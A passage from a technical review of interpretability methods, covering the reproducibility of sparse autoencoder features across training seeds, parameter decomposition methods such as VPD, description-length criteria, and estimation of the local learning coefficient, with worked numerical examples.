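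Suppose features A1 and A2 have cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with B1, and both have a cosine of 0.1 with B2. Nearest-neighbour pairing matches both to B1, for an average of 0.85. One-to-one pairing matches A1 to B1 and A2 to B2, which lowers the average to 0.5. The choice of pairing method seems to matter little in real dictionaries. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) that the two methods selected almost the same matched features, with an overlap of 0.978.

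Most studies then count a pair as the same feature if its cosine is at least 0.7, so their measure of stability depends on a cut-off. Paulo and Belrose require this of both the encoder and decoder directions, and require the two pairings to agree. A cosine of 0.7 rarely arises by chance, since random directions in 512 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.035. But the cut-off is still fairly loose. It allows angles of up to about 46°, so two features at right angles to each other can both match a third.

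Continuous measures avoid the cut-off. The simplest is the average cosine of the pairs. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, define a distance instead:

d = min over P of ‖D − D′P‖

D and D′ contain the two dictionaries' features, scaled to length 1, and P reorders the second dictionary. For two features u and v of length 1, ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v). With F features, d² is therefore 2F × (1 − average cosine), so the distance and the average cosine can each be calculated from the other.

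If no cosine is negative, the average also equals the area under the curve of the share of pairs above each cut-off from 0 to 1. But an average of 0.65 could mean that every pair has a cosine of 0.65, or that half have 0.95 and half have 0.35. Publishing the whole distribution would show which. Paulo and Belrose found two groups, one of close matches and one of poor ones.

### Different seeds, different features

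Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the seed. The two autoencoders shared 42% of their features. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When they trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight.

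Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where the feature was active, but its counterpart in the other dictionary had an alignment of only 0.10. A search for a feature could therefore succeed in one dictionary and fail in another.

The 30% and 42% figures also depend on the settings. Overlap fell with larger dictionaries and more active features and rose with longer training. ReLU dictionaries overlapped more than TopK ones. Earlier studies of small ReLU dictionaries in GPT-2 found more than 90% of features in common.

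Good reconstruction does not reliably predict whether an autoencoder's features will reappear in another. Ghosh and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with different amounts of data and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. At 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference's, but only 2% of features strictly matched the reference. At 50 million tokens, 29% did.

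Ghosh and colleagues also prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data converge to the same features under four conditions:

1. Both runs minimise the same kind of loss.
2. Their samples are large enough for the measured loss to approach the true loss.
3. Training finds the best dictionary.
4. Only one dictionary is best, apart from the order of its features.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between dictionaries to a failure of the third condition, because the loss has many local optima where training can stop. If they are right, better training methods could make dictionaries agree. Better training would not help if the fourth condition fails, and some evidence suggests that it does.

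### One subspace, many ways to divide it

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active at a time. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a match. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of them. They classed 52% of features as stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 10% as unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

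Removing stable features did much more damage to reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing unstable ones, even though the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. They used this ratio because unstable features are active less often. The unstable features mostly responded to fragments of words. Among features with good automatic descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively.

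Although the unstable features differ between runs, they tend to occupy the same region of activation space. A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose that activations point equally often in every direction in a plane, and that an autoencoder has three features for the plane but can use only one at a time. The best it can do is to space the features evenly:

| Run | Directions of the three features | Variance left unexplained |
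|---|---|---|
| first seed | 0°, 120°, 240° | 29% |
| second seed | 60°, 180°, 300° | 29% |

Every feature is 60° from the nearest feature in the other dictionary, so the cosine is 0.5 and none of the features match. Yet both dictionaries describe the same plane equally well, and more data or training would not favour either one, so only the plane is reproducible.

The cut-off can also hide this kind of disagreement. With four features at right angles, the worst possible rotation is 45°, which gives a cosine of 0.707. All four features would count as shared at a cut-off of 0.70, but none would at 0.71.

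Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the first group almost perfectly with every seed, but features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. So training may miss real features if they are crowded into a small subspace.

In GPT-2, the main directions of one run's unstable features described a second run's unstable features nearly as well as the second run's own main directions did. The subspace these features occupy had an effective rank of 59–65% of the layer's 768 dimensions, or about 450 to 500, compared with about 80% for stable features. Any two 450-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space must share at least 132 dimensions, so some of the agreement is unavoidable. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they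 haven't shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

Longer training reduced the share of unstable features at first, but the share levelled off at around 8% with 10 billion tokens. This plateau is consistent with the shared-subspace explanation, though persistent local optima could also cause it. Stable features nearly vanished when the researchers used a randomly initialised GPT-2, so a high rate of reappearance isn't automatic.

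### What stability costs

The activation rule has a large effect on stability. These results are for the same GPT-2 layer and dictionary size:

| Activation rule | Features active at once | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
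| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |

ReLU with a penalty is by far the most stable but reconstructs the activations least accurately. JumpReLU looks like a good compromise because it explains nearly as much variance as TopK with 64 features and has about a third as many unstable features. The effect of dictionary size is less predictable than Paulo and Belrose found. Quadrupling the dictionary size raised the share of unstable features from 6% to 47% in one Pythia-160M layer but lowered it from 22% to 9% in an early layer of GPT-2.

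Gerasimov and colleagues also built a dictionary from several runs. They pooled the features, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained about as much variance as an ordinary dictionary and had fewer unstable features. Some of the improvement in stability is expected because they selected features that reappeared. The brief training also made some features less reproducible, which suggests that less stable directions help with reconstruction. The method requires several full training runs.

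Jedryszek and Crook tried a cheaper remedy, weight regularisation, which adds a penalty on large weights to the loss:

λ (‖W_enc‖² + ‖W_dec‖²)

If the decoder columns have a fixed length of 1, as they did in the language-model experiments, their part of the penalty is constant, so the penalty affects only the encoder. In TopK autoencoders for Pythia-70M, the share of live features that appeared across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%.

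But about 90% of the features died. With 40 features active at once, 1,699 of 16,384 survived. About 35% of the survivors were shared, which is roughly 600 features, while 2% of the full dictionary is roughly 330, so the number of shared features rose much less than the percentage did. Longer training might have produced some of the same gain, since the dictionaries that Ghosh and colleagues trained on little data also started at 2%.

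Regularisation also seemed to improve steering, in which researchers add a feature to the model's activations to change what it writes. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%. However, the researchers counted only features with a usable description, which included all 300 sampled from the ordinary dictionary but only 185 of 300 from the regularised one. Counting the other 115 as failures would lower the regularised rate to 8.0%. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary, but they did not test this directly by training an ordinary dictionary with about 1,500 features.

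### Unstable dictionaries in physics networks

As with circuits, different dictionaries could still support the same conclusions about a network. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, report such a case in small networks that solve physics equations. They trained three networks for each of six equations, then three 512-feature autoencoders for each network. The average cosine between matched features was 0.353, and only 1.5% of pairs exceeded 0.7.

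Weak sparsity probably explains part of this disagreement. The layer has 128 neurons, and an average of between 77 and 141 features were active at once. With about as many active features as dimensions, the autoencoder can divide the space in many different ways.

To see where a feature matters, Patil and colleagues removed it and found the smallest share of the equation's domain (its positions and times) that contained 80% of the change in output. They state that this share varied by less than 0.05 across networks for four of the six equations, and conclude that causal localisation is stable even though the dictionaries aren't. But the table they cite doesn't support this claim. It gives spreads of 0.11 to 0.33, which may be larger because they also include differences between physical quantities. They also used only one autoencoder per network, so the measurement can't show whether two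 dictionaries for the same network would locate an effect in the same place.

Another of their results better supports the general idea. For each equation, they looked for the feature that best tracked a physical quantity, such as the gradient of the temperature. The best correlation averaged between 0.68 and 0.94, depending on the equation, and its standard deviation across networks was at most about 0.05. So retrained networks can contain similarly good matches for known quantities, even though the full dictionaries have little in common. This helps only a researcher who already knows which quantity to look for.

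### Representational atoms

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, start from a definition of what a basic unit should be. A set of directions D consists of atoms if every activation is a sum of at most K of them and the atoms are nearly at right angles to one another. They measure overlap between atoms with a special product instead of the ordinary cosine:

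⟨dᵢ, dⱼ⟩ = dᵢᵀ (DDᵀ)⁻¹ dⱼ

This addresses a version of the rescaling problem. Stretching or shearing a layer's activations changes the ordinary angles between features, even if the next layer undoes the change and the network's output stays the same. The special product doesn't change, so it describes the network independently of the coordinates chosen for its activations.

The proposal has two tests. Fidelity is the share of variance that the atoms reconstruct. Stability has an unusual meaning here. It measures whether the atoms in one dictionary can be told apart, not whether another seed would find them. Hu and colleagues prove that each activation has only one decomposition if the largest overlap, μ, satisfies

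μ < 1 / (2K − 1)

Two decompositions with K atoms each can differ in at most 2K atoms, and with overlaps this small, that difference can't cancel to zero. Real dictionaries rarely satisfy the condition for every pair of atoms and every activation, so the stability score is the largest share q for which the condition still holds when μ is replaced by the q-quantile of the overlaps between pairs, and K by the q-quantile of the number of atoms used per activation.

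Hu and colleagues tested an autoencoder that learns both a positive and a negative threshold for each feature. It had the highest average fidelity and stability in all eight combinations of model and dataset, with stability above 98% each time. On Wikipedia text in Gemma-2-2B, a TopK autoencoder with 50 active features had a stability of only 39%.

The proofs assume that every atom has length 1 under the special product, which is impossible when there are more atoms than dimensions. The squared lengths always add up to the number of dimensions, so they average 1/96 in the Gemma-2-2B dictionaries, which have 96 atoms per dimension. Dividing each overlap by the atoms' lengths corrects the condition for a unique decomposition.

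The stability score still depends heavily on how many features are active. With K = 50 active features, overlaps must be below 1/99. About 37% of pairs of random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions would meet that requirement, so the TopK dictionary's score of 39% is little better than chance. Reducing K to 20 raised its score to 85%, but the share of random pairs that meet the requirement would also rise, to about 78%.

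Memorisation could also produce high scores. A dictionary with a separate atom for every activation would have perfect fidelity and, because K would be 1, perfect stability. The Gemma-2-2B dictionaries had about 221,000 atoms for 300,000 activations per layer, so partial memorisation is plausible. Testing on activations kept out of training would show how much of the fidelity remains.

Hu and colleagues also present a theorem that autoencoders with thresholds can identify the atoms. It assumes that the active atoms are strong enough to stand out from the interference of the others, and that the decoder already contains the correct atoms. Under these assumptions, suitable thresholds would activate the right ones. The theorem doesn't show that training would find those atoms, or that a second seed would find them again.

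## Can description length choose the settings?

A dictionary with a separate feature for every activation reconstructs everything, but it is as long as the data it describes. The minimum description length principle counts both costs. It favours the explanation that takes the fewest bits to write down, including the bits needed to correct its errors. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, give the usual formula for a model M of some data D:

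L(D) = L(M) + L(D | M)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to state the model, and L(D | M) is the number needed to state the data to someone who already has the model.

### A calculation in bits

Suppose the six components with shares of 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04 belong to a network with 4,096 components, so naming one takes log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits. Suppose also that stating the behaviour without any explanation takes 100 bits, and that naming a component saves bits in proportion to its share.

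| Components named | Bits for names | Bits for unexplained behaviour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 12 | 60 | 72 |
| 2 | 24 | 35 | 59 |
| 3 | 36 | 20 | 56 |
| 4 | 48 | 10 | 58 |
| 5 | 60 | 4 | 64 |
| 6 | 72 | 0 | 72 |

The total is lowest with three components. Naming a component is worthwhile only if it saves more than 12 bits, which requires a share above 0.12. The analyst who reported three components happened to use the same cut-off.

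The analyst who reported five components could defend a cut-off of 0.05 in the same way. If stating the behaviour takes 240 bits, because the analyst wants more decimal places or more inputs, the cut-off becomes 12/240 = 0.05. Keeping the original 100 bits but using a code that names each of these components in 5 bits gives the same cut-off. So the principle fixes the number of components once someone has chosen a coding language and decided how much precision matters. I think this still improves on choosing a share directly, since analysts can agree on both choices before they see any scores.

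### Splitting the weights into parts

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, applied the principle to a network's weights. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, writes the full list of weights θ as a sum:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each P is a parameter component, a set of weights that can span several layers. For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over many neurons. Setting the right parameter component to zero should then remove that fact and leave unrelated outputs unchanged.

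The parameter components have to add up to the original weights, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each should be as simple as possible. Training works as follows:

1. Run the network on an input and use gradients to estimate how much each parameter component affects the output.
2. Keep the k parameter components with the largest effects, add them together, and run the network with only those weights.
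3. Adjust the parameter components so that the two outputs match, the full sum stays close to θ, and the active ones use few directions in each layer.

In practice, k is an average over a batch of inputs. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, including one that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, but Braun and colleagues often had to tune it extensively.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) report in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that the earlier method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, worked only in a narrow range of settings. The right answer was hard to find if k, the number of parts allowed to be active, was too high or too low. If every input uses three mechanisms and k is 2, training has to merge mechanisms to reproduce the output. If k is 6, training can split each mechanism in two without exceeding the limit. The analyst therefore had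 to choose k, which description length was supposed to determine.

### Learning what each input needs

Stochastic parameter decomposition removes k. It splits each weight matrix W into simpler pieces called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

A subcomponent measures how far the incoming activation points along v and writes that amount in the direction u. A small extra network predicts the subcomponent's causal importance g for each input, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by a random mask:

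m = g + (1 − g) × r

Here r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays fully on, while one with g = 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. The output has to stay the same whatever the random numbers are, and a penalty on the sum of g^p pushes the importances towards zero. Different inputs can therefore use different numbers of subcomponents.

The random strengths keep subcomponents that cancel each other out from being counted as unimportant. Suppose one subcomponent adds 2 to an output and another subtracts 2. Switching both off changes nothing, so a simpler test would miss them. Switching off only one changes the output by 2, so the random strengths reveal that both matter.

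Bushnaq and colleagues still had to choose five settings besides the optimiser's: three loss weights, the exponent p and the number of random masks per training step. But the method solved all the earlier toy problems and two harder ones that its predecessor had failed to solve.

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, extended the method to transformers, using information from other tokens to predict importance. They decomposed GPT-2 small on two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and the other about Tiger Woods and golf. Only 96 subcomponents were active. Suppressing one or two of these in the original model made it much less likely to predict the correct sport for one athlete, with little effect on its prediction for the other.

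With so little data, training could also write a new, smaller computation into the unused subcomponents. The description would then be shorter, but it would describe a different network. Christensen and Smith tried to prevent this by replacing only some layers at a time. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) also restricts the data, to save computing power, and looks only for the mechanisms that process a chosen set of inputs.

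### Testing against the worst ablations

Random masks can miss serious faults. Suppose 50 subcomponents judged unimportant each add 1 to an output and another 50 each subtract 1. Setting their strengths at random typically changes the total by about 3, but keeping the first group and deleting the second changes it by 50.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore added a search for the most damaging masks. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), aims for four properties:

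- **Parameter-faithful:** the parts add up to the original weights.
- **Minimal:** each input needs as few parts as possible.
- **Mechanistically faithful:** the output stays the same when the unimportant parts are weakened or removed in any combination.
- **Simple:** each part does as little as possible.

A leftover term, which always counts as unimportant, makes the sum exact. Simplicity needs an extra penalty because one subcomponent can serve two unrelated mechanisms. Splitting it in two wouldn't reduce the number of active subcomponents on any input, so the penalty on importance gives no reason to do it. VPD adds a cost that grows slightly faster than use:

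cost = s × log₂(1 + s)

Here, s is roughly the number of tokens on which the subcomponent matters. A subcomponent that matters on 512 tokens has a penalty of about 4,609, while two that matter on 256 tokens each have a combined penalty of about 4,099.

The logarithm can be justified by counting bits. Rounding a weight does harm every time the network uses it, so frequently used weights need more precision. If the harm grows with the square of the rounding error, a subcomponent used four times as often needs one more bit per weight. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they found the formula largely by trial and error.

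They also don't want protection against every possible mask. A network that packs many mechanisms into few neurons has small interference effects that normally cancel out, as in the example with 100 subcomponents. Calling all of those important would make every description long. So when they evaluate a decomposition, they apply the same masks to a whole batch of inputs, which makes the search find recurring faults rather than coincidences.

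The result still depends heavily on how long the search runs. The KL divergence from the original model's output was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues have no fully satisfying rule for how much robustness to require, but they suggest considering which changes a researcher would realistically make to the model.

### VPD on a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They started with 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 remained in use, and each token needed 205 on average. The table shows how well the model predicts text with different parts switched on. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

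| Parts switched on | Loss | Training compute matched |
|---|---|---|
| original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| all subcomponents, without the leftover term | 2.72 | 82% |
| random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11% |
| importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The cut-off on importance makes little difference to the loss. But the description is far from complete, since the important subcomponents alone do only as well as the original model did 12% of the way through training.

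They compared VPD with transcoders, sparse dictionaries that imitate what a block of neurons does. With all four blocks replaced, VPD had a smaller increase in loss for the same sparsity, under three ways of counting active parts. This comparison favoured VPD, which trains on the model's final output, while transcoders usually train on each layer's activations. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also trained transcoders on the final output:

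| Method | Increase in loss under training conditions | Increase in loss when the inputs change |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on inputs with earlier layers' errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The best transcoders beat VPD in the conditions they were trained for, but did much worse when errors from earlier layers were added to or removed from their inputs. VPD performed more steadily across these conditions, which is good evidence that its parts are more closely related to the original computation than the transcoders' are. For an auditor, this probably matters more than having the lowest loss in one condition.

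One case study shows how a short description can mislead. When the model had to close an angled bracket, it gave the correct token a probability of 0.547. Removing the relevant subcomponents of the second layer's attention output lowered this to 0.015. Bushnaq and colleagues then removed the same subcomponents from a reduced model containing only those selected for this prediction. With the unimportant parts switched off, the probability stayed close to 1, as if the attention output didn't matter. Under adversarial masks, it fell to 0.021, close to the real effect. Selecting subcomponents without the adversarial test gave a much smaller circuit of 14 subcomponents, which failed completely under adversarial masks.

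### More capacity, same number of parts

The masks also discourage the feature splitting seen in sparse autoencoders. Suppose VPD made separate copies of a "pet" mechanism for dogs and cats, each producing the mechanism's full output. On a sentence about dogs, the dog copy alone would give the right output, but the masks would sometimes turn on the cat copy too, doubling the output.

When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original number, between 6,500 and 7,000 were in use each time, whereas the number of transcoder features in use rose roughly in line with dictionary size. They used a different criterion for "in use" in this test, which probably explains why the subcomponent count is below 9,972. The stable subcomponent count is the clearest case where the method determines a number that the analyst would otherwise have to choose.

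A second test is less convincing. In a small transcoder dictionary, 57% of features had more than one match (a cosine similarity above 0.5) in a larger dictionary, compared with 2.7% of subcomponents in VPD. But VPD's subcomponents rarely resemble any from another run, so few of them could have had two matches.

### Different seeds, different parts

Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with five seeds and measured the average cosine between each part and its nearest match in another run.

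| Method | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on activations | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on activations | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on final output | 0.35 |
| VPD, directions read (v) | 0.52 |
| VPD, directions written (u) | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD before training, whole subcomponents | 0.01 |

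The figure for whole subcomponents is low partly because the cosine between two subcomponents is the product of the cosines of their u and v directions, so cosines of 0.5 in both directions give only 0.25 overall. Even so, VPD is much less consistent than ordinary transcoders, and grouping subcomponents into larger components raised the figure only to 0.32.

Several equally short descriptions may exist, just as sparse autoencoders could divide the same plane equally well in different ways. Bushnaq and colleagues think that networks may have a space of equally good decompositions, and they consider mechanistic faithfulness more important than agreement between seeds. That priority is fair, but an auditor still couldn't expect a second run to return the same list of parts.

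### Editing the model by hand

Parts made of weights have a practical advantage, because an engineer can change them directly. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a subcomponent that responds to the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced the direction it writes with one that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would produce surprised faces:

W′ = W + (u_new − u)vᵀ

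The edit worked, with some side effects. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, which are small add-ons to the same weight matrix. An adapter trained on 947 examples achieved the change with fewer side effects than the manual edit. One trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects on nearby text but more on other text. Bushnaq and colleagues describe their example as cherry-picked and think such edits are mainly useful when there is little labelled data.

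VPD did badly in an independent test on larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) decomposed one weight matrix in each of three models and asked a judge model to spot the odd one out among five text examples. Guessing would score 0.20. VPD scored 0.37 in GPT-2 small, 0.20 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.22 in Qwen-3-8B. Removing the VPD components most closely tied to a chosen feature affected that feature no more selectively than removing random components did.

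Cao and colleagues argue that the weights alone allow too many decompositions. Their method ties each component to a feature in the model's activations, and it scored between 0.57 and 0.68 on the same test. However, they set the average number of active components to 32 by hand, much as was done in attribution-based decomposition. They trained VPD to the same sparsity, and it might have done better with different settings.

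### The settings VPD still needs

VPD has more settings than the method it replaced. These are the main ones for the language model:

| Setting | Value | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the importance penalty | 0.0002 | too high ruins reconstruction, too low leaves too many parts active |
| Weight of the frequency penalty | 0.0001 | too low lets parts combine unrelated roles |
| Exponent p | falls from 2.0 to 0.4 during training | high values are easier to train, low values are closer to counting parts |
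| Adversarial search | 3 updates per training step, learning rate 0.01 | needs retuning for other models |
| Available subcomponents | 38,912 | should exceed the number needed, ideally by no more than a factor of two |

Bushnaq and colleagues report that the importance penalty and the two learning rates (for the decomposition and for the adversarial search) usually need the most tuning. Like the 12 bits needed for a name in the earlier calculation, the weight of the importance penalty sets how much extra error is acceptable in exchange for one fewer active part. A full coding scheme would determine this weight, but in VPD the researcher tunes it by looking at sparsity and reconstruction.

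Description length appears more directly when they group subcomponents from different matrices into larger components. The cost of a grouping is:

cost = Σ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ)

Here k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of tokens on which group i matters, and rᵢ is the number of subcomponents in it. The first term is the description length needed to name the group, and the second is the length needed to describe its contents. The parameter α sets the balance between them.

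Suppose there are 1,024 groups, so naming one takes 10 bits. Two single subcomponents each matter on 100 tokens, including 80 on which both matter. Describing them separately takes 200 × (10 + α) bits. If they are merged, the group matters on 120 tokens and takes about 120 × (10 + 2α) bits. Merging therefore shortens the description if α is below 20. If they shared only 50 tokens, α would have to be below 5.

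Choosing α therefore sets how often two subcomponents must matter together before they count as one, which is another cut-off. The calculation also treats a subcomponent as important on a token only if its importance exceeds 0.01. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune α carefully and rarely used the groups, because single subcomponents were usually interpretable.

### Which description should be short?

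Bushnaq and colleagues raise a more basic problem that better tuning wouldn't solve. VPD shortens the description of the weights used on each input, but researchers want a short description of the computation. A list of 205 subcomponents doesn't show how they interact through the network's nonlinear functions, and those interactions could be much harder to follow for one list than for another of the same length. Bushnaq and colleagues call their measure a proxy and say the field lacks a general way to measure how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

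Gauderis and colleagues offer a theory of what the description should include. They treat an explanation as a compressed message about the network, made of parts whose individual meanings combine to explain the whole. Researchers can compute exactly what the network does, so Gauderis and colleagues propose setting an error tolerance ε and finding the simplest explanation within it. In the example with six components, a tolerance of 20% of the behaviour gives three components and 5% gives five. The user has to choose both the tolerance and the error measure.

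They divide the length of an explanation into two costs. Representation complexity covers the parts and the connections between them, and interpretation complexity is the cost of relating the parts to concepts a person understands. Compression improves an explanation only if

decrease in representation complexity ≥ increase in interpretation complexity

If a new decomposition saves 300 bits of representation but its parts take 400 more bits to explain to a person, the total description length grows by 100 bits. A dictionary of efficient but strange parts could fail this way.

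The coding language determines the first term. A description with probability P under the chosen code takes −log₂ P bits, so an analyst who expects sparse structures to be easier to understand can give them higher probabilities and therefore shorter descriptions. Gauderis and colleagues prove that compression always improves the explanation if the code ranks decompositions by how easily people understand them. But that ranking is most of what an analyst would want to know, and nobody has a reliable way to measure human understanding in bits. The right code may also differ between an engineer and a regulator.

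Even the simplicity of the parts depends on how the network is laid out. Braun and colleagues note that their penalty can assign the same computation a higher complexity when it spans several layers than when it fits in one. They speculate that a version of the local learning coefficient might avoid this, because it measures complexity from the shape of the loss around the trained weights.

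## Can the shape of the loss measure internal structure?

Training stops at weights where the loss is low. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, measures a network's complexity by how many nearby weight settings have almost the same loss. If many do, the data constrain only some of the weights, so the network is simpler than its size suggests.

### Measuring the room

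Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the trained network's loss. This volume depends on the tolerance ε, which is a cut-off. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, avoid choosing a tolerance by asking how fast the volume shrinks as ε approaches zero. Apart from an occasional logarithmic factor, the volume follows

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

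where c is a constant and λ is the local learning coefficient.

Suppose a network has a single weight w, trained to w = 0. If the loss is w², it stays below a tolerance ε as long as w is between −√ε and √ε. This range has width 2ε^(1/2), so λ, the exponent of ε, is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. Making the tolerance 16 times smaller divides the width by 4 in the first case but only by 2 in the second, where the loss is flatter near its minimum. Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the analyst halves a small tolerance.

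If the data fully constrain d weights, λ is d/2. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ. If the loss is (u + v)², raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so λ for the two weights is only 1/2.

The coefficient does not depend on how steep the valley is. At any given loss tolerance, a loss of 100w² leaves a tenth as much room as w², but lowering the tolerance shrinks the room at the same rate in both cases, so λ is 1/2 for both. Lau and colleagues prove that any smooth, reversible change of variables leaves λ unchanged. This solves the rescaling problem, because rescaling a ReLU neuron's weights without altering the network's output is such a change.

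The definition still needs a dataset, a loss function and a neighbourhood around the trained weights. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that enlarging the neighbourhood can't raise the coefficient but may lower it by including a flatter region.

### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can measure this volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead let the weights wander near their trained values and record how much the loss rises:

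1. Start at the trained weights.
2. Take many small steps, each combining a move that lowers the loss on a batch of examples, a pull back towards the starting point, and random noise.
3. Discard the early steps, average the loss over the rest, and compute

estimate = t × (average loss − loss at the trained weights)

Here t is the inverse temperature, and a higher t keeps the weights closer to the bottom of the valley. Lau and colleagues set it to n / log n for n examples. Ideally, the sampler visits a setting w with a probability proportional to

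exp(−t × L(w) − (γ/2) × distance²)

where L is the loss, the distance is measured from the trained weights, and γ is the strength of the pull.

Without the pull, this gives the right answer in both one-weight examples. The average loss is 1/(2t) for w² and 1/(4t) for w⁴, so multiplying by t gives 1/2 and 1/4.

The pull makes the estimate depend on how steep the loss is. For a loss of aw², the estimate is at/(2at + γ). With t = 636 and γ = 100, it is 0.46 for w² but only 0.06 for 0.01w², although the true coefficient is 1/2 for both. So the temperature and the pull together act as a soft cut-off that mostly excludes shallow directions. The analyst also has to choose the step size, the batch size, the number of steps and how many early steps to discard.

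### Where the estimates work and where they fail

Lau and colleagues checked their estimates on deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear function. Mathematicians have worked out the exact coefficients for these networks, and the estimates matched them closely in networks with up to 100 million weights.

No values are known for ordinary networks. In an image classifier, Lau and colleagues found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries each training step into the next) all lowered the estimate and raised test accuracy, even when the training loss was close to zero. They recommend comparing estimates only between similar models, which is sensible because an error common to all the models would matter less.

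*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) criticises the pull as ad hoc and notes that the sampler needs many passes through the data to settle. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) found a more serious problem in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, when they ran the sampler on a larger model, Pythia-1B, with the standard software's settings. The sampler moved the weights by about three or seven times their typical size, depending on the step size. None of the runs ended in the region where the model's predictions stay nearly the same, so the sampler was measuring a different part of the loss landscape.

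Most of the estimates were also negative, although the true coefficient can't be. The sampler's downhill steps had fine-tuned the model on the test examples, so its loss fell below the starting value. Keeping the weights in the right region required a pull of about 700,000 instead of 100, but at that strength the loss had almost no influence on where the sampler went. Ji and colleagues therefore conclude that researchers have to restrict the sampler to the region directly, because tuning its settings won't keep it there.

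### A comparison with a known mechanism

Ji and colleagues then tested whether this geometry agrees with what researchers learn by intervening on a network. They used all 154 saved stages of Pythia-1B's training and measured each of its 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 blocks of neurons). The model's task was to close nested brackets of four types. At the end of training, its top prediction was the correct closing bracket 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are often valid too. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the correct one first 86% of the time.

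They found a circuit of 26 components using only interventions, without looking at the geometry. Its five stages encode the current bracket, keep track of which brackets are open, read the type that needs closing, select the matching closing bracket and shape the final prediction. Removing the directions that store the open brackets lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. This is strong evidence that the circuit works as described.

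To measure the geometry, they moved one component's weights by small random amounts and discarded any move that changed the predictions too much. The limits were hand-set cut-offs, such as a KL divergence of 0.02. They compared three main measures with the effect of removing the component:

- Total curvature adds up how steeply the predictions change over all directions in the component's weights.
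- The count is the estimated coefficient at a high inverse temperature, where it mostly counts the directions that the data constrain.
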